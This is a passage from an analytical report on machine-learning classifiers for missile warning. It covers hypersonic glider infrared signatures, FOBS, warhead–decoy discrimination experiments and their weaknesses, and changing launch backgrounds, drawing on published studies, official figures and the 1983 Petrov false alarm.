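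The original gap can be divided among three causes. Replacing the heating calculation lowers the brightness by a factor of three, from 370 to about 120 kW/sr. Setting the glider's angle of attack to 14 degrees lowers it by a factor of four, to 29 kW/sr, and the greater height lowers it by a further factor of 1.3. The angle of attack was the largest single cause and explains about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

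Tracy and Wright also pointed out an unresolved discrepancy between two simulations of the same glider that used similar fluid-dynamics methods. For a speed of 5.4 kilometres per second and an angle of about 15 degrees, Niu and colleagues found roughly 100 kW/sr in the SBIRS band in 2019, while Candler and Leyva found about 18. Niu's glider was flying 5.5 kilometres lower, but judging by how much Candler and Leyva's result changed with height, the denser air there would raise their figure only to about 22.

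Even so, Niu's figure probably doesn't support the claim about DSP. In the other two calculations, the DSP band contains 12 to 13% of the brightness in the SBIRS band. The same share of 100 kW/sr is about 13 kW/sr, below the threshold of 20 kW/sr. The evidence therefore favours Candler and Leyva on DSP, while all three calculations support detection by SBIRS at high speed. These results come from simulations, and the SBIRS threshold is an outside estimate from 2004.

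The two sides also argued about motives. Tracy and Wright blamed exaggerated claims about gliders on the interests of the organisations that build gliders. Candler and Leyva rejected this. They acknowledged that the Defense Department had funded the development of their methods but said that its officials had not influenced the work. The journal's *Editors' Note* points out that the supposed difficulty of detecting gliders helps to justify spending on new satellites.

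### What the dispute means for training data

A DSP training set built from the 2020 calculation would have given every fast glider a bright, continuous track after burnout. By Candler and Leyva's figures, the real data would contain only the boost plume. A model trained on that set might mistake a glider for a failed launch or a short-range missile because the track ends at burnout.

Brightness rises steeply with temperature. By Planck's law, a surface at 1,500 kelvin is about nine times as bright at a wavelength of 2.8 micrometres as one at 920 kelvin. Even a well-tested temperature simulation therefore leaves brightness uncertain by a wide margin. Candler and Leyva report that their code matched Space Shuttle measurements to within 100 kelvin at almost all of 16 sensors. That is good agreement on temperature, but an error of 100 kelvin on a surface at 1,000 kelvin would change its brightness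 at this wavelength by 40 to 60%.

Engineers often add random variation to simulated data, perhaps 10 or 20% in brightness, but that would not have covered a factor of 15. They should instead vary the assumptions, drawing a different angle of attack, mass, drag and heating method for each simulated flight and discarding combinations that could not stay in the air. That check alone would have ruled out a glider at 5.5 degrees with a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6.

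They can also train a model on one team's simulations and test it on another's. If a model trained on Candler and Leyva's gliders fails on Niu's, it has learned details that the experts do not agree on. Passing the test proves less, because both simulations could share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about the shape of a foreign glider.

Designers can also change a glider's heat signature. Wright and Tracy (2023) show in *Hypersonic Weapons* that surface temperature depends on speed, drag and lift, and that flying slower limits heating effectively. They note that the United States now concentrates on gliders that fly below about Mach 12 over a couple of thousand kilometres, which would be dimmer than the HTV-2. A model trained on hot intercontinental gliders could therefore perform poorly on slower regional ones, even if its simulations were correct.

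### What satellites in low orbit can add

A satellite in low orbit is much closer to the glider, and with the same optics, a sensor 1,000 kilometres away collects about 1,300 times as much light as one 36,000 kilometres away. In the Chinese paper's calculation, the Space Tracking and Surveillance System, an experimental American programme, would receive a signal from an intercontinental glider 1,000 to 100,000 times stronger than the noise. Tracking needs a ratio of only about 3, and recognition about 30. An error in the glider's temperature would affect this calculation as it affected the American studies, but a signal 15 times weaker would still be strong enough for both.

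The newer American design has two layers. According to CSIS's *Complex Air Defense*, satellites with a medium field of view in the Space Development Agency's tracking layer would find a glider and cue the Missile Defense Agency's Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS). The Missile Defense Agency launched two HBTSS prototypes in February 2024 and announced that June that they had collected data on a hypersonic test flight. So sensors in low orbit can observe at least one American test vehicle, but settling the dispute over brightness would take published measurements of a known glider at a known speed, height and angle.

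Wright and Tracy doubt that the HBTSS satellites are needed, arguing that they would be costly to maintain and that radars can detect gliders early enough for interceptors to engage them. But their example is the defence of ships surrounded by other ships with radar. A warning centre determining which part of a continent is under attack has no such ring of radars, so the case for the satellites is stronger there.

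These satellites may also supply new features for a model. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles' Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable*, the analyst Dahlgren says researchers are studying gliders' wakes, where reactions with material torn from the glider's surface may emit light at unusual wavelengths. Candler and Leyva cite earlier work by Niu that estimated the hot gas's glow to be several orders of magnitude weaker than the surface's. A wake could still help identify a glider at close range, but nobody has published a signature that a model could use.

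### The Chinese flight of 2021

China appears to have combined an orbital flight with a glide vehicle in 2021. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Bugos, American intelligence sources said that a rocket carried a nuclear-capable glider through low orbit and around the globe on 27 July. The glider came down within two dozen miles of its target. The newspaper later reported a second test on 13 August. RUSI describes only a test in August and says it used a Long March rocket. Long March rockets are China's standard space launchers, so if RUSI is right, the boost phase would have looked like that of an ordinary satellite launch.

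China's foreign ministry said that China had carried out a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. This doesn't contradict the report of a glider, because a space shuttle returning to Earth is itself a hypersonic glider, as Stein, Lewis and LaFoy (2021) tell listeners in *A Fractional Orbital Bombardment System with a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*.

The physicist James Acton suspects that China was developing a FOBS, but he accepts in *China's Tests Are No Sputnik Moment* (2021) that it could have been testing a spaceplane like the American X-37B, or a vehicle with several possible uses. He adds that tests of spaceplanes and of some orbital weapons could be indistinguishable. A test's label in a signature library might therefore depend on what China intends to put inside the vehicle, which no sensor can record.

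The maintainers could avoid guessing by splitting the entry into two fields. The first would describe what the sensors recorded, such as "entered low orbit, re-entered, glided", and the second would give the probable purpose with a confidence rating. A model trained on the first field would learn to recognise the flight whether or not Acton's suspicion is correct. The ambiguity also makes returning American spaceplanes useful because, although they are not weapons, they can provide real measurements of speed, height and temperature during a gliding re-entry from orbit.

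### Estimates of numbers and of the threat

The most specific official forecast is a chart by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, DIA's *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025).

| Weapon | China, 2025 | China, 2035 | Russia, 2025 | Russia, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOBS | None | 60 | None | Fewer than 12 |
| Boosted hypersonic weapons | 600 | 4,000 | 200–300 | 1,000 |

The second row includes both glide vehicles and aeroballistic missiles, which combine a partly ballistic flight with manoeuvres in the air. DIA gives no separate figure for glide vehicles. PISM, a Polish research institute, notes that DIA published this graphic when there was no formal National Intelligence Estimate, which all the US intelligence agencies would have prepared together.

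Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, later told senators that more than 16,000 missiles would threaten the United States by 2035, according to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*. The figures for that year in DIA's chart add up to about 16,500, so her total adds little and may come from the same forecast. Orbital weapons would make up less than half of 1% of that total, and DIA expects traditional ballistic missiles to remain the main threat. DIA's director, Lt. Gen. Adams, told Congress in 2026 that China and Russia were "aggressively pursuing" new systems such as glide vehicles (*Lt. Gen. Adams Witness Statement*).

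Experts disagree about how much these weapons matter. Michael Griffin, a former head of Pentagon research, called the 2021 test "a really big deal". Yaffe told the Senate that China's work on FOBS and a strategic glider creates new challenges for deterrence. Acton points out that China has been able to hit the United States with nuclear warheads since the 1980s, and that American missile defences were never meant to stop a Chinese attack. Bowen and Hunter, in *Chinese Fractional Orbital Bombardment*, think it unlikely that China has developed ground-breaking technology and warn against treating a prototype as a deployed force. Jaganath Sankaran, a specialist in missile defence, told the newsletter Payload that the test was a political surprise but not much of a technical one, since the Soviets had done it before.

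The sceptics have the better argument about deterrence, because a new route adds little danger to a country already exposed to nuclear attack. But most of their points don't address warning. Even a few dozen orbital weapons would matter if they could reach command centres before anyone recognised the launch as an attack. FOBS are therefore worth preparing for despite their small numbers, though this doesn't justify treating every unfamiliar space launch as a FOBS attack.

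### What a model could report

A model can assess an object in orbit without classifying it as a satellite or a weapon. It can calculate where the object would land if it braked at each point on its first revolution, and report the earliest time it could hit defended territory. The calculation needs only the orbit and a range of plausible braking burns. Used alone, it would flag many harmless objects, since China made 93 space launches in 2025 by Adams's count and some of what it launches will pass over the United States. Operators would need other evidence to rank these reports, such as a launch from a missile silo, several launches at once, or an orbit too low for a useful satellite.

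For a glider, the most useful output is the area it can still reach. Wright and Tracy give an approximate formula for the distance it can cover while slowing from speed v to speed v₁:

r = (L/D)(v² − v₁²) / (2αg),

where L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and α is a number slightly below one that allows for the curve of the Earth. With a ratio of 2.6, a glider moving at 3 kilometres per second can travel at most about 1,300 kilometres further, and one moving at 1.6 can travel about 350. Turning shortens these distances. The model can redraw the area with each observation, so operators would see the possible targets narrow instead of receiving one predicted impact point that keeps moving. If the satellites lose the glider earlier than Tracy and Wright first calculated, the last area they can draw will be larger.

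Neither output identifies the payload. DIA thinks China may already have deployed a conventionally armed glider that can reach Alaska. In August 2026 The Straits Times' *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away* reported, citing one unnamed person, that China had also built gliders that release air-to-air missiles against distant aircraft. A glider targeting a tanker plane could have the same plume, speed and heat as one with a nuclear warhead, so the model should report the payload as unknown.

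## Separating warheads from decoys not seen in tests

In space, a long-range ballistic missile's warheads usually travel with the empty last stage and scraps of insulation, and sometimes with decoys, so anyone assessing the attack has to work out how many of the objects are weapons. Models for this task have as few real examples to learn from as the models for boosters and gliders. Decoys add a further difficulty, because a country may be able to develop some of them without ever flying them.

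### Why light and heavy objects travel together

Above about 100 kilometres there is almost no air to slow an object, and gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally. A warhead, a balloon and a piece of insulation that leave the missile at the same speed therefore follow the same path. This group, which the American Physical Society calls a threat cloud, stays together through the midcourse phase, the 20 to 30 minutes of coasting between burnout and re-entry.

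Air then separates the objects by weight. Fontana and Di Lauro (2022), in *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense*, give the standard formula for drag. Dividing it by the object's mass m gives the deceleration:

a = CρAv² / 2m,

where C is the drag coefficient, ρ the density of the air, A the cross-section and v the speed. Suppose a 500-kilogram warhead and a 5-kilogram decoy of the same size and shape, with CA equal to 0.1 square metres, fall through the air at an altitude of 80 kilometres at 7 kilometres per second. The warhead decelerates at 0.09 metres per second squared and the decoy at 9. Five seconds later the decoy is more than 100 metres behind. A 250-kilogram replica would lag by only a few metres.

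This happens too late to help a warning centre. *Booster Characteristics*, the 1984 background paper, says warheads reach an altitude of 100 kilometres a little over two minutes before impact, while the American Physical Society says less than a minute. The shorter figure fits the geometry better. At the 1984 paper's re-entry angle of 23 degrees, a warhead at that altitude has about 256 kilometres left to travel, which takes 37 seconds at 7 kilometres per second, or slightly longer as it slows. By either figure, a leader who meant to respond before impact would already have had to decide.

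The threat cloud also takes time to form. A bus like the MX's spends about 500 seconds after burnout adjusting its path and releasing warheads and decoys. Stein, Lewis and Lair write in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that most missiles begin releasing objects well within 100 seconds of burnout, but that a few take much longer to finish. A count made ten minutes after launch may therefore be incomplete.

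### What a missile can release

Penetration aids are devices that a missile carries to confuse a defence. Public studies describe these main kinds, along with debris that has a similar effect:

- Light decoys are usually balloons. They weigh so little that one missile can carry many.
- Replicas resemble a warhead in weight as well as appearance. They remain convincing for longer during re-entry, but a full-weight replica takes up payload that could have carried another warhead.
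- Disguised warheads reverse the idea of a decoy. The attacker changes the warhead's appearance, for example by enclosing it in a balloon like the empty ones around it.
- Chaff is a cloud of small reflectors that produces a radar echo of its own.
- Jammers are transmitters that interfere with a radar.
- Incidental debris includes the spent stage, insulation and parts of the release mechanism. An attacker can add to it by breaking up the stage, and the American Physical Society says that North Korea has demonstrated this ability.

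American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that Russia and China had spent decades working on decoys and would probably sell the technology. In June 2024 North Korea claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, although South Korean video suggested that the test failed. Russia has released decoys from its short-range Iskander missiles in Ukraine, but analysts can learn little from them about objects that coast through space for half an hour.

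The American Physical Society thinks an attacker might need flight tests to be confident in decoys that imitate a warhead. Balloons that hide a warhead might need only ground tests, which foreign sensors would not observe. The lack of a library entry is therefore weak evidence that a country has no such balloons. Disguising a warhead also makes the library's entries for bare warheads useless, because they no longer describe what the radar will detect.

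### What a classifier can measure

Radar cross section measures how strongly an object reflects radar waves. It rises and falls as the object turns, in a pattern that depends on the object's shape. Byl (2010), in *Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data*, used synthesised patterns to train a support vector machine, a program that finds the best boundary between classes. Methods like this need a large labelled database. In Byl's example, patterns 1,000 data points long would require 10,000 labelled examples, far more than flight tests can supply.

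Motion is a second feature. A warhead usually spins to keep itself pointing forward, and its axis may trace a small cone, whereas debris tends to tumble. These movements slightly change the frequency of the radar echo. For a point moving along the line of sight at speed v, the change is 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. If a warhead's tip is 0.7 metres from its centre of mass and its axis circles 1.5 times a second at an angle of 5 degrees, the tip moves at about 0.6 metres per second. This shifts the frequency by up to 38 hertz at a wavelength of 3 centimetres but by less than 2 hertz at 70 centimetres. The warning radars use the longer wavelength, so the wobble would be much harder to measure with them. The United States also has a shorter-wavelength X-band radar on a floating platform, which has to be in position beforehand, and a newer S-band radar in Alaska.

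Infrared sensors can track an object's temperature. Even a fairly large object 100 kilometres away fills only one pixel, according to *Estimating Shape and Micro-Motion Parameter of Rotationally Symmetric Space Objects*, so the classifier has to use changes in that pixel's brightness. A light object warms and cools quickly because it stores little heat. If heat spread evenly through each object, the 5-kilogram decoy would cool 100 times as fast as a 500-kilogram warhead with the same surface and material. But objects near room temperature emit mostly at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, far from the short-wave band the warning satellites use to detect plumes. The American interceptors carry suitable sensors, but these detect the objects only about a minute before the collision.

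| Feature | When sensors can measure it | How cheaply an opponent can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar cross section over time | Most of midcourse | Cheaply, through shape and coating |
| Wobble and spin | Most of midcourse, best at short wavelengths | Fairly cheaply, through the distribution of weight |
| Temperature history | Midcourse, with long-wave infrared sensors | Cheaply for the temperature itself, less so for its rate of change |
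| Deceleration | About the last minute | Expensively, because it requires mass |

The American Physical Society lists features an attacker can vary, including shape, coatings and weight distribution. The ranking of features by how hard they are to change is an inference from physics. If it is right, a warning model has to rely mainly on the features that are easiest to change, because deceleration can't be measured early enough.

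An attacker could also spoil the radar measurements with a nuclear explosion at high altitude, which ionises a large region of thin air and distorts radar signals passing through it. In 1963 Pentagon researchers studied ionised regions far weaker than a nuclear explosion would create. Radars in the same band as the warning radars made tracking errors averaging 4 kilometres, and an object's apparent cross section varied by a factor of 10,000. A classifier trained on echoes through undisturbed air would have no comparable examples.

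### Two experiments with warheads and decoys

Published studies report high accuracy, but mostly on objects that were also in the training data. Persico, Clemente and colleagues (2017), in *On Model, Algorithms, and Experiment for Micro-Doppler-Based Recognition of Ballistic Targets*, used measured data. They placed replicas in front of a laboratory radar, on a robotic arm that reproduced the wobble and spin of ballistic targets. Two replicas, a plain cone and a cone with fins, represented warheads. The other three, a sphere, a cone and a cylinder, represented "confusing objects". The team recorded each replica ten times from each of nine angles, for a total of 450 ten-second recordings. They then repeatedly trained the classifier on a random 70% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

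The classifier separated warheads from confusing objects more than 99% of the time with the best of three methods and ten seconds of data. Another method reached about 90%. All five replicas appeared in both training and testing.

The team also tested the classifier on one object that it had left out of training, a model of a spent booster. The classifier could answer "unknown", which was correct in this case. With ten seconds of data, the best method gave that answer more than 90% of the time. With two seconds, it called the booster a warhead more often than unknown, and the simplest method did so with every length of data. The booster was 5 metres long, five times the length of the other objects, and turned much more slowly, so it should have been easy to recognise as new, and easier than a decoy built to look like a warhead.

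Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022) used only simulated data in *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*. They modelled eight objects in four classes (warheads, heavy decoys, light decoys and debris) on one trajectory observed by five radars. Accuracy, averaged over nine machine-learning methods, was between 64 and 93% for single radars and between 92 and 97% when they combined all five.

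These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on another flight. Wei and colleagues cut each radar's 280-second record into windows that started one second apart, then trained the classifier on a random four-fifths of them. For the two radars with ten-second windows, neighbouring windows share nine seconds of data. A test window has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so the classifier was tested on data almost identical to its training data.

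The simulated classes were also unusually easy to separate by wobble angle. Warheads wobbled at 5 or 8 degrees, heavy decoys at 10 or 12, and light decoys at 15 or 20. A real decoy that wobbled at 7 degrees would fall within the warheads' range.

The weakest radar measured each object once a second, too slowly to follow a wobble that repeats 1.5 or 2 times a second, while the best took 500 measurements a second. The weakest radar's F1 score for warheads, which falls when a classifier misses warheads or mistakes decoys for them, ranged from 12.5 to 58% depending on the method. This result may carry over to real radars. In a large attack with many decoys, a warning radar would have to divide its time among hundreds of objects, so its data might look more like the weakest radar's.

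Neither team tested its classifier on a type of decoy left out of training. Engineers can run that test without new data by holding out each decoy type in turn. They should also keep all the data from each flight in either the training set or the test set. Combining radars is a weaker safeguard against new decoys than the 97% suggests, because all five classifiers were trained on the same simulated decoys and a new type could fool them all at once.

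### American flight tests with countermeasures

The largest public record of tests against decoys comes from missile defence. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system's interceptors in Alaska and California are meant to hit a small number of warheads in space. The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests of the system between 1999 and 2024.

As of 2021, none of these tests had included complex countermeasures, which the Missile Defense Agency and the Pentagon's operational test office define as the "use of target dynamics and penetration aids". Some tests included decoys, but the designers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. It is not publicly known whether any of the targets tumbled, which would have made their brightness vary. A hit under these conditions shows that an interceptor can tell a warhead from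 decoys its engineers already know, but it is little evidence that the interceptor could do the same with new ones.

The Missile Defense Agency takes a more favourable view of its tests. In a passage quoted by the American Physical Society, it says the tests discourage other countries from acquiring missiles by "sending a credible message" about America's ability to defeat missiles in all phases of flight. The operational test office lends some support to this view. It concluded in 2024 that the complete system had shown it could defend against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures".

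Both accounts can be accurate, because the American Physical Society accepts that the system may have some capability against simple threats. They differ on how much that capability matters. The society argues that effective countermeasures are probably widely available, and if they are, an attacker has little reason to use only simple ones. The society has the better case on the public record, since the test office's conclusion doesn't extend to complex countermeasures.

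Each flight test costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency says that testing faster would require more trained staff and facilities, so it relies heavily on simulation. The test office reported in 2021 that the simulations' treatment of countermeasures and debris lagged behind realistic threats. The American Physical Society adds that the agency developed its own models of foreign threats, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated.

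These tests measured how well interceptors hit targets. There is no comparable public record of how accurately the warning system counts warheads. The interceptor and warning systems share radars, so the tests may have supplied useful echoes from decoys. But the decoys were American, so a library of their echoes, like a library of Minuteman plumes, may not represent what an adversary would launch.

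### How new decoys change a count

Suppose an attack consists of 10 warheads and 90 decoys. A classifier finds 95% of the warheads and mistakes 10% of the decoys for warheads. Its list of suspected warheads contains, on average, 9.5 warheads and 9 decoys, so about half the list is correct. Then the attacker introduces better decoys, and the classifier mistakes half of them for warheads.

| | Familiar decoys | New decoys |
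|---|---|---|
| Warheads on the list | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Decoys on the list | 9 | 45 |
| Total on the list | 18.5 | 54.5 |
| Share of the list that are warheads | 51% | 17% |

The classifier still finds warheads as well as before, so a test that used only warheads would show no decline. Some echoes that used to indicate a warhead now often come from a decoy, which is concept shift. It is not prior shift, because the proportion of decoys in the attack hasn't changed.

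Engineers could make the classifier stricter. If its scores for warheads and decoys follow normal distributions with equal spread, then cutting the share of new decoys it mistakes for warheads back to 10% would also cut the share of warheads it finds from 95% to 64%. The list would then contain, on average, 6.4 warheads and 9 decoys. Retraining on the new decoys would help only if some measurable feature still distinguishes them from warheads.

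Operators might instead correct the count for known errors. If the classifier accepts A of T objects, finds a share r of the warheads and wrongly accepts a share f of the decoys, the estimated number of warheads is

W = (A − fT) / (r − f).

With the familiar decoys, this gives (18.5 − 10)/0.85 = 10 warheads, which is correct. If the new decoys arrive and operators still use the old value of f, it gives (54.5 − 10)/0.85, or about 52, although there are still only 10 warheads. The estimate is wrong because the correction depends on an error rate that nobody has measured for these decoys.

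### What decoys can and cannot hide

Decoys rarely conceal that an attack is under way. Infrared satellites detect the boosters before the missiles release anything, and *Booster Characteristics* notes that a decoy booster would have to match the huge heat output of an intercontinental missile. In practice that means building another large rocket, and its owner would usually do better to put a warhead on it. If the satellites record ten boosters, operators can be fairly confident that ten large rockets flew, whatever the radars detect later.

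Knowing the number of boosters isn't enough to determine the number of warheads. One hundred objects from ten missiles could be ten warheads and 90 decoys, or 100 warheads if each missile can carry ten. Identifying the booster type narrows the range when the missile is small. If operators know that the type carries at most three warheads, they can rule out any total above 30, including the mistaken estimate of 52.

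Decoys may also distort the estimated targets. A decoy released gently beside a warhead makes it seem that more weapons are aimed at the warhead's target. A decoy released with a stronger push may seem to have a different target. On an intercontinental path, each extra metre per second at burnout moves the predicted impact point by about 5 kilometres, so small differences in speed could make an attack on a few places look like an attack on many.

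A leader may infer the attacker's purpose from the size and targets of an attack. Ten warheads might suggest a limited strike or an unauthorised launch, and the leader could wait for more information. Fifty-two heading for missile silos might look like an attempt to destroy the country's land-based missiles, which would put the leader under pressure to launch them before they are hit. But if the classifier rejects disguised warheads as debris, a large attack looks small, and the leader may wait and lose forces that could have been launched or moved. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after that mistake, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. These are inferences about incentives, and a real decision would also depend on the political crisis and other intelligence.

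A single warhead count hides this uncertainty, so a model should report the number of boosters separately and give a range for the warheads. In the example, engineers who acknowledged that the rate of wrong acceptances could be anywhere from 10 to 50% would report ten missiles carrying between 10 and 52 warheads. This range is wide, but it contains the true number and shows the leader that the attack could be much smaller than the list of suspected warheads suggests.

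## Tracking changes in harmless launches

A model's false-alarm rate depends mainly on how well it handles harmless launches, and these are changing too. Companies are flying new rockets from new sites, and armies have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles in recent wars. Those missiles count as harmless for an American warning system only in the sense that they are not an attack on the United States.

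### More rockets, and different ones

Orbital launch attempts rose by almost half between 2023 and 2025, then levelled off.

| Year | Orbital launch attempts worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 223 |
| 2024 | 259–263 |
| 2025 | 324–329 |
| 2026, to the end of November | 279 |

The ranges come from different counting rules. Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends* gives 223 launches for 2023 and 259 for 2024, while the astronomer Jonathan McDowell counts 263 for 2024 in *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages. For 2025, AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) cites a count of 324 that leaves out test flights of SpaceX's Starship, which were designed to stop short of orbit. Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026) includes three of those flights and gives 329. The 2026 figure comes from a Russian monthly summary, *Россия провела три космических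 запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11* (2026), and is four lower than the count at the same point in 2025.

Growth in the number of space launches is only a mild problem by itself. About two-thirds of the increase between 2023 and 2025 came from SpaceX, which went from 98 launches to 165 by Universe Magazine's count. These should be among the easiest launches to recognise because they are American and use one familiar rocket. A 25% rise in space launches, like that of 2025, would also have little effect on any single decision, since it would lower a 50% chance that a plume is a missile only to 44%. The trend can also reverse, and by October 2026 the launch rate had fallen for three months in a row, partly because Falcon 9 was flying less often, according to *Falcon 9 летает всё реже, но это самая востребованная ракета октября* (2026).

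New kinds of rocket matter more. ANI's *Global Space Investment set to cross USD 100 billion for first time* (2026), based on an investment firm's report, records that in the third quarter of 2026 India's Skyroot and Germany's Isar Aerospace reached orbit, and China recovered boosters from its Long March 10B and Zhuque-3 rockets. Skyroot's rocket relies mainly on solid fuel, Zhuque-3 burns methane and Isar's rocket burns propane, so their plumes will differ in ways that a model's training data from older launchers may not cover.

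Launch sites are changing as well. One of October's rockets launched from a platform in the Yellow Sea. It was probably China's Ceres-1S, a small solid-fuelled rocket built for launch at sea, which flew that month. A model that has learned to classify a solid-fuel plume over the ocean as a submarine's missile would misclassify this launch.

Reusable boosters add burns to a launch. The Vanguard's *Vandenberg sets record with 72nd launch of 2026* (2026) gives the timings for a Falcon 9 that left California on 27 October. Its booster separated after about two and a half minutes and landed on a ship at 8 minutes 23 seconds, which meant relighting its engines on the way down. The upper stage fired again in space about 53 minutes after liftoff. A satellite sensitive enough to detect all these burns would record a descending plume and a late one far from the launch site. An orbital weapon would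 also need a late burn in orbit to come down. Vandenberg's commander wants to reach 100 launches a year by 2027.

Jonathan's Space Pages lists 1,123 suborbital launches, such as research rockets and missile tests, in 1970, the highest known total for any year. It had recorded 239 for the first part of 2026. Operators have therefore dealt with large numbers of harmless launches before, but with different vehicles.

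### Missiles fired in wars

Wars cause the largest change in background launches. *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026), compiled from public reports by the American think tank FDD for its Long War Journal, shows how quickly Iran's attacks grew.

| Iranian operation | Ballistic missiles |
|---|---|
| April 2024, against Israel | About 120 |
| October 2024, against Israel | About 180–200 |
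| June 2025, against Israel and a US base in Qatar | About 550–570 |
| 28 February to 8 April 2026, against Israel, Gulf states and others | More than 1,400 |

The last figure is best read as a minimum. The counts for the United Arab Emirates, Israel and Kuwait alone add up to about 1,470 missiles (Jalal, 2026, *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States*). The launches were also bunched together. The Emirates' defence ministry reported 137 ballistic missiles on the first day (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*) and a running total of 186 three days later (Reuters, 2026). Between the ceasefire of 8 April and the end of June, Iran carried out nine smaller attacks, each with between two and about 30 missiles.

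Russia's launches at Ukraine are steadier. President Zelensky said in 2025 that Russia had fired about 770 ballistic missiles and more than 50 air-launched Kinzhals since January, according to Ukrinform's *Zelensky* (2025). Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* gives a lower average of about 60 ballistic missiles a month for 2024 and 2025, but 106 for November 2025. The two sources probably classify some missiles differently. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) counted 57 in December and about 76 in January 2026. The size of single attacks also varies. The Insider (2025) reported that Russia fired 26 Iskander-M or North Korean KN-23 missiles on one night in October 2025, compared with a previous maximum of 14 that year.

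Russia has also fired S-300 and S-400 air defence missiles, including modified training rounds in January 2026, at targets on the ground. Before the war, it would have been reasonable to label such a launch "air defence missile, no threat to the ground", but the same launch could now be an attack on a city. This concept shift arose from ordinary wartime use, without anyone building a new missile.

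### What the satellites report

The few public figures from American warning satellites also show an increase. Lockheed Martin, which builds the SBIRS satellites, said they detected nearly 1,000 missile launches in 2019, about double the number two years earlier. The 11th Space Warning Squadron reported about 2,700 in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Unit that Tracked Iranian Missiles Earns New Honor* (2025). If the two figures are comparable, detections nearly tripled in five years.

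Everstine reported in *Spacecom* that General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command, said in April 2023 that it had given allies and partners more than 11,000 warnings of launches since Russia's invasion began in February 2022. That is more than 9,000 a year, over three times the squadron's figure for 2024. The two figures may not count the same thing, since one launch might produce several warnings, or the larger number might include short-range rockets. The quiet shifts that Hayes describes, with between six and 20 missiles each, also imply a higher total than the squadron's, at least 4,400 missiles a year if there are two shifts a day.

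Even for the best-observed attack, Iran's in April 2024, public counts differ by a factor of 2.5. FDD's Long War Journal lists about 120 ballistic missiles, while *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official Space Force article, gives more than 150 missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the alarm that sounds for each missile went off 300 times. Some of the difference may come from failed launches, cruise missiles or repeated alarms. Engineers can't measure a model's errors on that night without a list of what actually flew.

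Missiles are a minority of what the satellites detect. A general quoted in Grim's *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (2025) said they had detected thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events over two years. The other events include explosions, fires and plane crashes, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*. Wars produce more of these events as well as more missile launches, so the clutter is likely to grow along with the launches.

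### How Strategic Command sorts launches

SI 534-16, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, defines missile events broadly enough to include space launches, objects re-entering from space and air defence missiles as well as ballistic missiles. An event counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, American forces or interests, or allies. An Iranian missile aimed at Israel is therefore a threat under the instruction, but it is harmless background for a model that detects attacks on the United States. Engineers who reuse these labels to train such a model would have to separate attacks on the United States from other threats.

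Planned American and Canadian launches form a separate class of domestic events, which also covers foreign launches that use American or Canadian test ranges. Hayes quotes three categories for domestic and cooperative launches:

- Type 1 launches could become reportable events, and the sensors will probably detect them.
- Type 2 launches cannot become reportable events, but the sensors will probably detect them.
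- Type 3 launches are research rockets that the sensors might detect, although operators do not expect them to.

These categories depend on knowing about the launch beforehand and on assumptions about what each rocket can do. A research rocket large enough to look like a missile would make the assumption behind Type 3 less reliable.

### What governments announce

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in May 1988 to notify each other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead, through special communication centres in the two capitals, and give the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. If the launch is delayed, the notice stays valid for four days. The agreement doesn't cover space launches, research rockets or shorter-range missiles, and it doesn't require either side to describe the payload.

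The Hague Code of Conduct, which dates from 2002, covers more countries and more kinds of launch. Its members, now more than 140 states, promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general class of vehicle, time window, launch area and planned direction. Russia, the United States and India are members, but China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not, so the code leaves out some of the countries whose launches are hardest to interpret. The promise is political, and there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

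In 2000 the United States and Russia signed another agreement that would have added most space launches and many shorter-range missiles to their own exchange, but they never put the agreement into operation.

A rocket is more likely to be harmless if its launch area, time and direction match a notice. The model should still classify the sensor data independently and report any mismatch, because the notice is only the owner's account of its plans. Notices also omit brightness and fuel, so they cannot prepare a model for an unfamiliar plume. Combat launches usually come without notice. When Iran attacked the American base at al-Udeid in Qatar in June 2025, the crews at Buckley knew beforehand, but an officer in the BBC's *'Sparring in space'* described that as unusual.

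### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a Soviet command bunker south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The public account is based on his later interviews and reconstructions by physicists.

The Soviet satellites flew on elongated orbits and viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against dark space instead of the bright Earth. The design depended on rocket plumes being the only bright things against that background. Near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The system had been on duty for only about a year, so its designers had little experience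 of how the background changed with the seasons.

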